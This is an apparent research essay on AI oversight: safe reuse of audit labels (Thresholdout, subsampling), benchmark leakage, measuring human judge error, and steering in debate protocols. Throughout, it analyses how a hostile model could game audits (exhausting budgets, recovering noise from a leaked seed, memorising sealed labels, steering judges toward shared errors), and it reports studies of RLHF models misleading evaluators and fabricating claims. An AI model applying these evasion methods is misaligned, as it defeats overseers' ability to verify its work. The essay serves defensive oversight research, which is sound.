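Differential privacy offers partial protection by limiting overfitting to the sample. If developers train the reward model privately, the assistant can query it any number of times and learn no more about the labels than the finished model reveals, because differential privacy survives post-processing. But as training changes the assistant, its outputs may become unlike the ones that people labelled, and the theorems cover only averages over the original population. A reward model can predict ratings well on that population and still be badly wrong about the new outputs.

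### Fresh and reused randomness

Reuse is dangerous even when the dataset is just a random number. In the earlier example with the numbered list, the procedure adds the overseer's secret number R to the model's number Y and asks the question at that position. If the model later finds out which question the human received, it can subtract Y from the question's position to recover R. This doesn't matter if the overseer draws a new R each time. Each question then has a 0.1% chance of being bad, so 1,000 questions include about one bad one on average. If the overseer keeps the old R, the model can choose every question from the second one onwards.

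Reuse can also make a disastrous number of errors more likely, even if no secret leaks. Suppose the model picks each question from a pool of 32 random questions, and the pool has a 3.15% chance of containing a bad one. If each of 100 rounds uses a fresh pool, a model that knows every human mistake gets about three bad questions asked on average, and almost never more than 50. If all 100 rounds share one pool, the average is the same, but there is a 3.15% chance that all 100 questions are bad.

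An overseer could also use fresh labels for every check, but this would take much more labeling. Estimating 1,000 averages to within five percentage points, with at most a 5% chance that any estimate misses, takes about 2,100 labels per check by Hoeffding's inequality. That is 2.1 million labels in total, or more than eight years of work for one person at 30 seconds per label. If the developers fixed all 1,000 checks in advance, they could use the same 2,100 labels for all of them.

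### Thresholdout

Dwork and colleagues designed an algorithm called Thresholdout for reusing a holdout set safely. To apply it to audits, an overseer could split a collection of human-labelled questions at random into an open set, which developers can use freely, and a sealed set, which only a trusted program can read. The overseer also chooses a threshold, such as four percentage points, and a budget B. The program then works as follows:

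1. It adds random noise to the threshold and keeps the result secret.
2. A developer submits a check, such as how often a new reward model agrees with the human labels. The program computes the average on both sets.
3. It adds fresh noise to the secret threshold and compares the gap between the two averages with the result. If the gap is no larger, the program returns the average on the open set.
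4. If the gap is larger, the program returns the average on the sealed set plus some noise. It also reduces the budget by one and draws new noise for the threshold.
5. When the budget reaches zero, the program stops answering.

For example, suppose a reward model matches 92% of the open labels and 91% of the sealed ones. The program will most likely return 92%, which the developer already knew. If a later version matches 95% of the open labels but only 84% of the sealed ones, the program will almost certainly return a figure near 84%, and the budget will fall by one.

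An answer from the open set reveals only that the two averages are close, so the loss of privacy depends on the budget, not on how many checks the developers run. Dwork and colleagues prove that the number of checks can grow exponentially with the size of the sealed set, as long as the number of checks that overfit grows more slowly than the square of that size. Unlike SparseValidate, Thresholdout also gives a corrected figure when a check fails.

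The constants in the proof are far too large for practical use. For 1,000 checks, a tolerance of ten percentage points, a 5% chance of failure and a budget of ten, the theorem requires about 17 million sealed labels. If the checks were fixed in advance, about 530 would be enough. Dwork and colleagues used much looser settings in their experiments, with 10,000 holdout points, and saw essentially no overfitting to the holdout. On pure noise, where an ordinary holdout had reported 63% accuracy, Thresholdout's figure was off by at most about four points. When 20 of the 10,000 attributes were related to the label, the analyst still found a good classifier.

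A hostile model could use up the budget by proposing candidates that overfit. The program would then stop answering, and the overseer would have to collect new labels or reject whatever remained unchecked. The sealed questions also need protection, because a system has to see a question to answer it. If it can store or transmit what it sees, it can get information about the dataset without going through Thresholdout.

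### How many queries a dataset can survive

If each query is answered with a plain average over *n* labels, the worst-case error after *m* adaptive queries is of order √(m/n), so the guarantee becomes useless after about *n* queries. Adding noise to the averages raises this limit to about *n*². For 10,000 labels, the limit rises from 10,000 queries to roughly 100 million, ignoring constants.

No efficient mechanism can do much better against every possible analyst. Hardt and Ullman (2014) proved a limit of about *n*³ queries in *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard*, and Steinke and Ullman (2014) lowered it to about *n*² in *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery*. Both results assume, as most cryptography does, that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. They also need data points with many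 possible values, because a large enough sample from a small set of values represents the population well whatever the analyst asks. Long written questions should easily meet this condition. If the data points are even more complex, the limits also apply to mechanisms with unlimited computing power.

The proofs use codes invented to catch film pirates. A distributor marks every customer's copy differently, so that even if several customers combine their copies, the marks on the result identify at least one of them. In the attack, the data points correspond to the customers and the mechanism's answers to the pirated film. Hardt and Ullman's analyst needs about *n*² queries to identify one data point, then repeats the process for the next. Steinke and Ullman's version uses a code suited to a television series, where the distributor can cancel each pirate's subscription between episodes, and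 it finds nearly all the points with about *n*² queries in total. The analyst then asks a query for which the sample is unrepresentative. Encryption stops the mechanism from learning anything useful from a query's values outside its sample.

This analyst knows the population and holds secrets about it that the mechanism lacks, an advantage that may seem unfair. *Adaptive Data Analysis in a Balanced Adversarial Model* (2023) removes it by having one party choose the population and another ask the queries. Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues (2026) note in *Is Randomness Necessary for Adaptive Data Analysis?* that the limit is still about *n*² without this advantage. The limit can fall to about *n* if the data points are correlated, as several labels from the same rater might be.

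In July 2026, Cohen and colleagues first posted a result about mechanisms that use little or no randomness, and they have since strengthened it with a proof they obtained using ChatGPT. They prove that an analyst with unlimited computing power can make any deterministic mechanism fail within about n log n queries.

The analyst keeps a list of every dataset the mechanism might hold. In the simplest version, the analyst puts the possible data points in order and considers asking what share of the population lies among the first *j* of them. An accurate answer is near 0 when *j* is 0 and near 1 when *j* covers everything. Adding one more point to the query changes the mechanism's answer only if its dataset contains that point, and most of the listed datasets do not. The answers from different datasets therefore can't all jump at the same *j*, so they must disagree at some *j*. The analyst asks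 that query, and any accurate answer rules out at least a tenth of the list. Points that appear in most of the listed datasets need separate treatment. With 10,000 data points, the proof's formula gives about 1.2 million queries before the mechanism must err by more than ten percentage points.

If the mechanism has *b* private random bits, the analyst adds every possible value of those bits to the list and needs about 6.6 more queries for each bit. A mechanism therefore needs on the order of *n*² random bits to withstand *n*² queries from such an analyst.

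No real AI system could keep such a list, and the attack has to be tailored to each mechanism. If secure pseudorandom generators exist, a deterministic mechanism can still answer about *n*² queries from efficient analysts by extracting a few random bits from its own sample and stretching them. A leak is a more realistic danger for an overseer. If a model learns the noise generator's seed, it can subtract the noise from every answer and recover the plain averages.

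### Using a few labels at a time

An overseer can also limit what the answers reveal without adding noise. Blanc (2023) proved in *Subsampling Suffices for Adaptive Data Analysis* that it is enough for each query to use a small random subsample of the data and have few possible answers. If each of *T* queries uses *w* data points and has *r* possible answers, the required dataset grows like w√(Tr), whereas fresh data for every query would require *wT* points.

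Blanc's proof bounds the mutual information between the dataset and all the answers by 4Tw(r − 1)/n, where T is the number of queries, w is the number of labels drawn for each query, r is the number of possible answers to each query, and n is the number of stored labels. Suppose a trusted program answers each query by drawing one of 10,000 stored labels at random and returning yes or no. After 1,000 queries, the answers contain less than one bit of information about the dataset, although they take 1,000 bits to write down. To estimate an average, the program can draw many labels this way and report the share of yeses. Mutual information is only an average measure, but Blanc also proves bounds that hold with high probability for this voting method.

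Blanc points out that many algorithms already subsample their data, including stochastic gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks. But a gradient for a large reward model has millions of numbers, and so far too many possible values for the bound to be useful. *Adaptive data analysis via subsampling*, an undated explanation of Blanc's result, adds that the method is awkward for leaderboards because scores from small subsamples are noisy. It contrasts this with the Ladder, a mechanism that reports a new score only when an entry clearly beats the previous best. The Ladder can handle exponentially many entries, but it tracks only the best score.

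### Why benchmarks have held up better than the theory

The worst-case limits look alarming for ordinary machine learning. *Natural Analysts in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Zrnic and Hardt, 2019) counts a query for a list of *d* averages as *d* separate queries. By that count, one gradient for a reward model with a billion parameters is a billion queries, though they don't depend on each other. Researchers have also reused the same public test sets for years, which by these limits could have badly inflated their published scores.

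*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) examined whether repeated use of the same test sets had led image classifiers to overfit to them. Recht and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labelled images, by closely following the original procedures. Accuracy fell by 3–15% on CIFAR-10 and 11–14% on ImageNet, but the evidence suggests that overfitting to the old tests was not the cause. Overfitting should have made recent models lose the most accuracy, because their designers had seen the most earlier results. Instead, each percentage point gained on the old test corresponded to more than one point on the new one. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder.

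Roelofs and colleagues (2019) had a cleaner comparison, because the organisers of about a hundred competitions on the website Kaggle had kept fresh test data from the same distribution. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) reports that Roelofs's team found little evidence of substantial overfitting. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) says its authors were "deeply surprised" that so much reuse had done so little harm.

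Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) tested overfitting directly in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* by training 36,000 models on five image and language tasks. In each run, they trained 30 versions of a model with different settings, then compared the version that did best on separate validation data with the one that did best on the test set. Choosing on the test set inflated the scores, but often by less than other sources of random variation, and it hardly changed the ranking of the models. The description-length bound helps explain why, since a choice among 30 versions conveys less than five bits about the test set and so makes a misleading result at most 30 times as likely.

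Zrnic and Hardt offer a more general explanation, which is that ordinary analysts make limited use of what they learn. Their "progressive" analysts gradually forget old answers. At each step, the effect of earlier answers on the analyst's state shrinks by a factor λ below 1. After *m* queries for lists of *d* averages, the error is then of order

√(K · d · log(m)/n), where K = log(1/(1 − λ))/log(1/λ),

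ignoring logarithmic factors. The error depends on *m* only through a logarithm because an analyst who forgets behaves almost like one who sees only the last few answers. With λ = 0.9, K is about 22, and with λ = 0.99 it is about 460. Their "conservative" analysts do the opposite and give less and less weight to new answers. Zrnic and Hardt show that gradient descent fits their definitions in various settings, which may be part of the reason it overfits so little.

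### An analyst that wants to overfit

This is good news for developers who reuse labels honestly, but it doesn't settle what a hostile model could do. In Zrnic and Hardt's model, the protection comes from how the analyst uses past answers. An analyst who writes down every answer has λ = 1, and the improved bound no longer applies. An AI agent with a log file can do the same, so an overseer cannot rely on it to forget.

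Deliberate attacks can raise scores. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) describes an attack on a simulated leaderboard that reported every score in full. The attack caused strong overfitting when the researchers shuffled the outcomes so that there was nothing to learn, and moderate overfitting on random splits of the real data. Fregonara and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Koleiev and colleagues in which a single model deliberately tuned on test data reached the top ranks of leaderboards. Stable rankings among honest entrants therefore give an overseer little reason to trust any particular model.

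A model may also see the labels directly. When Fregonara and colleagues trained their models on the test data, every architecture scored at least 98.9%. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) reports that GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, scored well on leaderboards after training on public test sets, but did not generalise meaningfully.

Benchmark answers already leak into the training data of widely used models. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four public base models, which haven't yet been trained as assistants. After answering one problem from HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out the next problems in order, with their reference solutions and an original typing error. Over many such runs, it reproduced 96% of the set. Counting every leaked example as wrong lowered its average over 20 benchmarks from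 85.2 to 68.6 and moved it from first place to last. This adjustment is harsh, since the model might have solved some of those problems anyway, but it lowered DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base's average by only 1.5 points. Thresholdout and subsampling can't prevent this kind of overfitting because they limit only what a model learns through the mechanism, so an overseer also has to keep the sealed labels out of training data.

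### Errors that every judge shares

None of these methods corrects an error that all judges share. If nearly everyone who labels proofs accepts a certain kind of flawed argument, the open and sealed labels contain the same mistake. A reward model that has learned this mistake then scores equally well on both sets, so Thresholdout detects no gap.

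## Can anyone measure how often, and where, human judges are wrong?

An overseer cannot detect a mistake that everyone makes from stored judgments alone, so they need another way to find out how often people are wrong. Every bound on steering multiplies the error share ε by some factor, which also multiplies any underestimate of ε.

Measuring ε would be simple if the overseer knew the right answers. The overseer would draw random questions from the baseline distribution μ, ask people to answer them and count the mistakes. If ε were 0.1%, a sample of 3,000 questions would contain at least one mistake about 95% of the time, so finding none would be good evidence that ε is lower.

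### Questions without ground truth

Wei Dai objected to Irving's proposal because many of the questions that an overseer would want people to answer have no source of correct answers to compare their answers with. One such question might be whether an experiment on one model provides much evidence about the honesty of a more capable one. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a page of the institute's research agenda, assumes that the quality of an AI system's output can be known in theory, for instance because the output's consequences are clearly good or bad. That doesn't help an overseer who has to decide before seeing the consequences. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* points out that nobody can safely deploy a dangerous system just to see whether it does harm.

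Irving replied that in some cases a more expensive process, such as a team of experts with plenty of time, gives more accurate answers. An overseer who knows μ could run this process on a sample and count how often ordinary judges disagree with it. But whenever a judge is wrong, either the judge disagrees with the experts or the experts are wrong too, so

ε ≤ D + r,

where D is the share of questions on which they disagree and r is the experts' own error share. Judges are also wrong whenever they agree with mistaken experts, so ε is at least r − D. If D is 0.2% and r is 1%, ε lies between 0.8% and 1.2%, although the comparison seems to suggest 0.2%.

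The overseer cannot directly measure r, and whole fields can be wrong together. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* gives the example of the luminiferous aether, a supposed medium for light waves that 19th-century physicists widely accepted despite a lack of evidence. Comparing one physicist's belief in the aether with those of a large panel of others in 1880 would probably have shown little disagreement.

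Expert checks also work only for questions experts can answer reliably. If 2% of μ is questions they can't, the overseer cannot show that ε is below 2%, however well people do on the rest. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* suggests experimenting on substitutes with known answers. These could be tasks that are easy for experts to judge but hard for others, or research problems that people solved after a model's training data ended. The overseer would then have to assume that people err about as often on the real questions as on the substitutes.

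### Setting ε by what the method can afford

Irving also suggested choosing ε by what keeps the method competitive rather than by what is safe. The overseer would raise the error share that the method has to tolerate until the method stops making progress on a task such as AI safety research, then lower it a little. Suppose the overseer wants the chance of a bad question to be at most 1%. Tolerating an error share of 0.1% allows a density ratio of 10, and 0.5% allows a ratio of 2, while 1% leaves the models no influence. If the method stops making progress at ratios below 4, the overseer might choose a ratio of 5, which tolerates an error share of 0.2%.

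The tuning shows how accurate people need to be but doesn't measure how accurate they are. If they are wrong on 2% of μ, a hostile model could get a bad question asked up to 10% of the time, and the tuning would not reveal it. Irving conceded that the option "isn't amazing". It is more useful together with expert checks, which can test whether people meet the tuning's target error rate of 0.2%.

Dai also doubted whether a method could tolerate even a small ε. In Irving's proposed remedy, a debater may overrule the answers to an ε-share of questions. Dai imagined a debate about one computer program, with the human replaced by an oracle that knows whether any program will ever stop running. Only a tiny fraction of all possible questions bear on that one program, so the debater could overrule every relevant answer. Human errors could likewise be concentrated on the relevant questions. If 200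 of a million equally likely questions bear on a safety claim, an error share of 0.1% allows 1,000 wrong answers, which could include all 200. Dai was unsure how relevant the analogy was, but it is a reason to choose a baseline made up mostly of questions about the task.

### Choosing the baseline

The choice of μ can greatly change ε even if the judges stay the same. In the following invented example, judges review code and answer three kinds of question.

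| Kind of question | Share judges get wrong | Share of ordinary questions | Share of debaters' questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up a fact | 0.1% | 90% | 20% |
| Tracing a short function | 1% | 9.9% | 50% |
| Spotting a timing bug | 30% | 0.1% | 30% |

Under the natural distribution of ordinary questions, ε is

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.099 × 1% + 0.001 × 30% ≈ 0.22%.

Under the induced distribution of debaters' questions, it is

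0.2 × 0.1% + 0.5 × 1% + 0.3 × 30% ≈ 9.5%.

Timing questions are 300 times as common among the debaters' questions as among ordinary ones. An overseer who starts from the natural distribution must therefore multiply 0.22% by a density ratio of 300. The resulting bound of 66% is valid but far above the true figure.

Measuring ε under the induced distribution avoids this slack, but the result may not stay accurate. If further training leads the debaters to ask only the timing questions that judges get wrong, ε rises to 30.5% even though the mix of topics stays the same. The overseer would therefore have to repeat the expert checks after every round of training. *When does debate help a weak judge* recommends auditing both the critic and the judge before using debate to label data from a new distribution. After training ends, the overseer can freeze the models and measure once, if the tasks stay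 similar and the models don't behave differently when they recognise a test.

The natural distribution does not depend on the debaters, so a measurement of ε stays valid for longer, but the distribution is hard to determine. A software company may have records of the questions its reviewers answer, but no such records exist for new kinds of research. A trusted question generator avoids this problem because the overseer can draw as many questions from it as the checks require. However, it works as a baseline only if it can produce every question the debaters can ask.

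### How a model's answer affects its judges

People may also judge differently once they have seen a model's answer. In the main experiment by Recchia and colleagues, 106 freelancers each answered 48 two-choice questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. They saw an answer from GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half of them also received GPT-4's suggestions about what to look up. The suggestions did not improve accuracy, which was 73% with them and 74% without. In both groups, the research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong.

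In their other experiment, 192 people answered four questions each, before and after talking to a language model. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, still below the model's 75%. People who first read the model's arguments for both answers did no better overall, but did better on the questions the model got wrong. AI judges can also be too trusting. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that AI judges who heard only one side erred mostly by approving wrong answers.

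A judge who always defers to a model is wrong exactly where the model is wrong, so the model determines which questions are in the error set. An estimate of ε from tests with an honest model may therefore be a poor guide to ε with a hostile one. It also seems wise to hide the model's answer from any experts who supply the reference answers. The evidence for this is limited, because ten people who researched the same questions without AI help also averaged 73%, although two of them scored higher than all 106 participants in the main experiment. Recchia and colleagues add that their null results apply only to the simple protocols they tested.

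Experimenters can also create ground truth by planting errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), researchers deliberately made some of an AI system's ratings of teaching videos wrong and had experts check the ratings. The experts detected 29% of the ratings that were off by two points, 41% of those off by three and 55% of those off by four. They did not always change their own rating after detecting an error. They revised 21% of their ratings where the AI rating was wrong and 17% where it was right.

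Judges' accuracy also depends on how AI assistance is presented. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) tested people on choosing which legal provision applied to a piece of illegal online content. When the AI assistant made a mistake, a different style of assistance raised their accuracy by 28 percentage points. A measured ε therefore applies to a particular interface as well as to particular judges and questions.

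### Do errors gather where reviewers miss them?

Planted errors may be easier to catch than the ones that remain after training. Suppose a model makes 100 errors in 1,000 outputs, and reviewers catch 80 of them. If training on the reviewers' feedback removes 72 of those 80 and none of the other 20, the model then makes 28 errors. But reviewers now miss 20 of the 28, or 71%, compared with 20% before.

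*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* makes this argument about AI agents that do safety research. It adds that agents may make mistakes that people typically wouldn't, which reviewers looking for typical human mistakes could overlook. For example, an agent might name a file scheming_test.py, which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. The paper does not measure how far training concentrates errors in this way.

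The best-known experiment on this question is reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). Wen's team used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual name for training with a reward model, to train models to answer questions about long stories and write short programs. Thirty-five freelancers then judged the answers, with up to three minutes for each, and ten students judged the programs, with up to ten minutes for each. Training barely improved the models' accuracy, but people approved wrong outputs more often after it.

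| Task and training signal | Wrong outputs approved before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model built for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The evaluators' overall error rate on programs rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. Their task was the same and only the model had changed, so the error rate seems to have risen because the new model gave them a different mix of programs to judge.

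However, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*) found serious problems in the code. The training program had cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models did not see the stories at all, so they could reward arguments for sounding plausible but could not check them. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories and used a newer model, training with the general reward model raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, whereas accuracy had stayed at about 50% in the original experiment.

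The original team answered that limited information is part of realistic human evaluation. Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the study with people, so they have not shown that the evaluators' results were wrong. They also accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. It remains uncertain how strongly ordinary RLHF has this effect when the model has enough information to answer correctly.

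More recent work replaces the human judge with an AI system. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, trained small language models to act as prosecutors in historical London criminal trials. The reward depended almost entirely on how far an AI juror's belief moved towards conviction. When the juror was initially sceptical, fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six.

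When Wei and colleagues asked the trained models whether these fabricated claims were true, the models more easily recognised those from later in training as false. Training should concentrate errors where judges miss them only if judges penalise the errors they can see, and this juror may have penalised few of them. The experiment therefore shows that rewarding persuasion can greatly increase fabrication, but not that training shifts errors to where people miss them.

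### Errors that judges share

Majority voting corrects independent mistakes but not shared ones, and a panel can make both. Suppose the error set contains 2% of the questions, and each judge has a 70% chance of being wrong on those and a 5% chance on the rest. If the judges err independently on any given question, majority voting has the following results.

| Number of judges | Wrong on a random question | Wrong on a question from the error set |
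|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.3% | 70% |
| 11 | 1.8% | 92% |
| 101 | 2.0% | over 99.9% |

Voting removes nearly all the scattered mistakes, but the panel's error rate cannot settle below 2%. A larger panel also makes a wrong verdict more likely on the questions a hostile model would choose. Choosing expert judges may not remove such questions, since *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) notes that even trained judges are prone to anchoring (relying too heavily on an initial figure), hindsight bias and errors in statistical reasoning.

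In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, individual judges in the main debate condition were right 57.6% of the time. Majority votes by people who had read a debate were right 62.5% of the time, and votes weighted by confidence were right 65.3% of the time, so more than a third of the verdicts were still wrong with either method. For panels made up of copies of one AI model, going from three judges to seven brought no significant improvement.

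Discussion did not help those copies either. The researchers had instructed some of the AI judges to hold true background beliefs and others false ones. In panels of seven copies, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one 8.6% of the time. In panels of different models, those rates were 11.1% and 27.8%. This suggests that mixed panels correct their mistakes better, though the study did not compare mixed and uniform panels of people.

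Judges' confidence partly indicates where they are wrong. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, 61.3% of answers from human judges who had read a debate about the claim were right. Among answers given with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, 75% were right. An overseer who relied only on these high-confidence answers would discard almost three-quarters of the total and still be wrong a quarter of the time.

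Dissent can also help locate errors. In the example with 101 judges, about 30 would vote against the majority on a question from the error set, compared with about five on any other question. The overseer could send the questions with the most dissent to experts. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) cites a review in which most major RLHF papers did not report how often their annotators agreed, so developers may not be collecting the necessary figures. Dissent does not reveal a mistake that nearly everyone makes, because the panel is then as close to unanimous as it is on an easy question.

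## How much steering does debate need, and can it work with less?

Like the cap on scores, a limit on steering in a debate also hinders a debater trying to show the human a real mistake. How much it hinders them depends on how many questions would expose a false claim.

### Pointing to a single flaw

Suppose Alice's claim holds only if 2²⁰ (about a million) small statements are all true, and exactly one is false. The debate repeatedly halves the list, as in the example with the primes, until one statement is left for the human to judge. An honest Bob who knows which statement is false must choose the correct half 20 times, which takes 20 bits. If all the statements are equally likely to be chosen under the baseline distribution μ, Bob raises the false statement's probability from about one in a million to 1, so the density ratio is about a million.

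A dishonest Bob can use the same 20 choices against a true claim by leading the human to a true statement that people mistake for a false one. In general, if the rules let Bob reach any statement he likes with probability *p*, he can reach a misjudged statement with the same probability, even if the tree contains only one.

Weakening the steering and asking more questions does not help. Suppose the rules cap the density ratio at C. An honest Bob then reaches the flaw with probability at most C/2²⁰ per question. If ε = 0.001, people misjudge about 1,049 of the statements. A dishonest Bob can divide his influence among all of them, so he reaches an error with probability up to 1,049 · C/2²⁰ per question, as long as this is below 1. With C = 100, an honest Bob needs about 10,500 questions to reach the flaw once on average, and in that many questions a dishonest Bob can reach about 1,049 errors.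 Changing C changes the number of questions but not the ratio of errors to flaws reached. That ratio falls only if people make fewer errors or if a false claim has to contain more flaws.

Capping Bob's steering also does not protect against Alice, who can put her one false statement where people will accept it, as she did with 91. An honest Bob then points to that statement and still loses.

Cleverer rules can't entirely avoid having debaters point the judge to what to read. Brown-Cohen and colleagues, who showed how few bits a judge needs to read, also proved that the judge must read at least log₂ *n* bits if the right answer can depend on any of *n* input bits. For an input of a million bits, that minimum is 20. This is because, if a judge reads *b* bits and uses each one to decide where to look next, there are fewer than 2ᵇ places the judge could end up looking.

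A judge who chooses randomly and may be wrong up to one-third of the time must still read all but at most three of those bits. To prove this, the team pairs up inputs that differ in only one bit and have opposite answers, with one pair for every input bit. For each pair, it constructs a single debate that is consistent with honest play by one side on the first input and by the other side on the second, so the judge can tell the two inputs apart only by reading the bit that differs. A judge who reads fewer than 17 bits can look at less than an eighth of the input, so both inputs get the same verdict in at least seven-eighths of the pairs, and the judge is wrong at least 7/16 of the time.

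This proof relies on inputs whose answer depends on a single bit, so a debate that excludes such inputs might need less pointing. The team leaves open how the count changes when the judge has to consult human values.

### When neither debater can find the flaw

Pointing also requires Bob to know where the flaw is. Suppose Alice claims that a large number is prime, when it is the product of two secret primes. She divides the possible factors into intervals and states for each interval that it contains no factor. A fast test shows both debaters that the number is not prime, so Bob knows that one of her statements is false. But he would have to factor the number to find out which one, and no efficient method for doing that is known. Bob therefore loses however much steering the rules allow him. This is called the obfuscated arguments problem.

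Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed prover-estimator debate to get around this. Bob states how likely each of Alice's sub-claims is to be true, instead of looking for the flaw. Alice then picks a sub-claim whose probability she thinks is wrong, says whether it is too high or too low, and earns a reward proportional to Bob's error. If one of *q* sub-claims is false and nobody knows which, Bob can give each a 1/*q* chance of being false. Whichever one Alice picks, he is probably off by only 1/*q*, and after another such round by only 1/*q*².

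A dishonest Bob could exploit the same leniency. Suppose Alice has a true argument with 100 essential steps. Bob could claim that exactly one step is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. His claim implies that each step is 99% likely to be true but that the conclusion is certainly false. Alice could then show only that he was off by one percentage point on any given step.

The protocol therefore needs true arguments to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each sub-answer has at most a probability *t* of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρ*t* of being wrong. The argument with 100 essential steps has ρ = 100. Alice needs a stable argument to be sure of winning with a true claim, but an honest Bob can beat false claims on average even without stability. The price of this caution is that some true claims lose. (A July 2026 revision corrected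 the definition. The original used conditional probabilities, which led to an error in the main theorem.)

Prover-estimator debate does not reduce steering, because Alice both writes the sub-claims and chooses which one to pursue. The theorems also treat the human's answers as the truth. If Alice leads the debate to a question that people get wrong, the wrong answer counts as correct, and Bob does best by predicting it.

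### Sampling among many flaws

In the protocol that Li and colleagues published in October 2026, chance decides where the debate goes. It applies to the same class of stable arguments and works as follows:

1. Alice answers the main question, breaks it into *q* sub-questions and answers each of those with yes or no. Her sub-answers must lead to her main answer under a rule that everyone accepted at the start, such as a majority vote. Otherwise she loses.
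2. Bob calculates how sensitive the result is to errors in her sub-answers. If the sensitivity exceeds a limit ρ, Alice loses.
3. Bob draws one sub-question at random, with probabilities that depend only on the rule and on Alice's sub-answers. The debate continues with that sub-question in the same way, for *d* levels in all.
4. A human answers the question at the bottom. Alice wins if her answer matches.

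The main example is a claim that counts as true if most of the published papers on a subject are correct and support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and Alice says that 66 of them are correct and support the claim. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so she is lying about at least 17 of her 66. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, the chance that she lied about it is at least 17/66, or just over a quarter. Bob does not have to know which papers are flawed, so Alice gains nothing by hiding the flaws well.

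His chance depends on how large a majority Alice reports.

| Papers that Alice says support the claim | Fewest lies if the claim is false | Bob's chance of drawing a lie | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 of 99 | 1 | 2% | 50 |
| 60 of 99 | 11 | 18% | 5.5 |
| 66 of 99 | 17 | 26% | 3.9 |
| 99 of 99 | 50 | 51% | 2.0 |

With a limit of ρ = 4, Alice has to report at least 66 supporting papers. If the true number is 60, her claim is correct, but she loses unless she finds another way to argue for it. Li and colleagues consider this restriction natural, because an argument that rests on fuzzy human judgments is suspect if any one of them could overturn it.

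For other rules, the sensitivity is the fractional block sensitivity. A set of sub-answers is critical if reversing all of them would change the result. Bob gives each sub-answer a weight of zero or more so that every critical set has a total weight of at least 1, and he makes the sum of all the weights as small as possible. That sum is the sensitivity, and he draws each sub-question with a probability proportional to its weight. In the example with 66 papers, each of the 66 has a weight of 1/17 and the others have a weight of 0, so the sensitivity is 66/17, or about 3.9.

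The proof that this works is short. If Alice's main answer is wrong, then correcting all her lies would change the result, so her lies form a critical set. They have a total weight of at least 1 out of at most ρ, which means that Bob draws one with probability at least 1/ρ. Alice then has to defend a false answer at the next level, where the same argument applies. After *d* levels, the human catches her with probability at least

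ρ^(−d).

For ρ = 4 and three levels, one debate has a 1/64 chance of catching a false claim, so about 190 debates give a 95% chance. If each question splits into 99 sub-questions, the full tree has 970,299 questions at the bottom.

Sampling doesn't give the same reduction when only one statement in a million is flawed. A claim that needs both halves to be true has a sensitivity of 2, and over 20 levels this multiplies to 2²⁰, or about a million, which is the size of the whole tree.

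Li and colleagues also proved that no other protocol can do much better, even if the checker sees the whole tree, gets help from an honest Bob and chooses each question in light of earlier answers. Their lower bound applies to trees whose bottom questions are all different and whose steps each have a sensitivity of at least ρ. For any checker that asks *m* of those questions, some change to the human answers reverses the correct verdict but changes the checker's chance of accepting by at most *m*/ρᵈ, because it affects a critical set of questions that the checker rarely asks. To be right 95% of the time both before and after the change, the checker therefore needs at least 0.9 · ρᵈ questions, or 58 in the example with three levels.

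The lower bound is consistent with the finding that a judge can settle a debate by reading 23 bits, because it counts every question that either Bob or the judge puts to human judgment. When the judge looks only at the flaw Bob points to, someone has already searched for that flaw. The bound also treats human judgment as a black box. Li and colleagues note that stronger results are possible for judges whose inner workings can be inspected, but find it implausible that such methods would carry over to people.

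### Alice still writes the questions

An honest Bob in this protocol has no influence over which sub-question comes next. A dishonest Bob could ignore the prescribed probabilities, so an overseer should have a trusted program draw the sub-question. This removes Bob's steering entirely, at least for rules as simple as a majority vote.

Alice can still steer, because she writes every sub-question and at each level can adapt the new ones to whichever the program has just drawn. To win with a false claim, she needs enough false statements that people will believe. At the bottom level of the majority example, she needs 17 out of 99, and she can take them all from the error set. The protocol doesn't limit how unusual her questions may be, so the density ratio is unbounded. People must also confirm that her way of breaking up a question is valid, and they may get that wrong.

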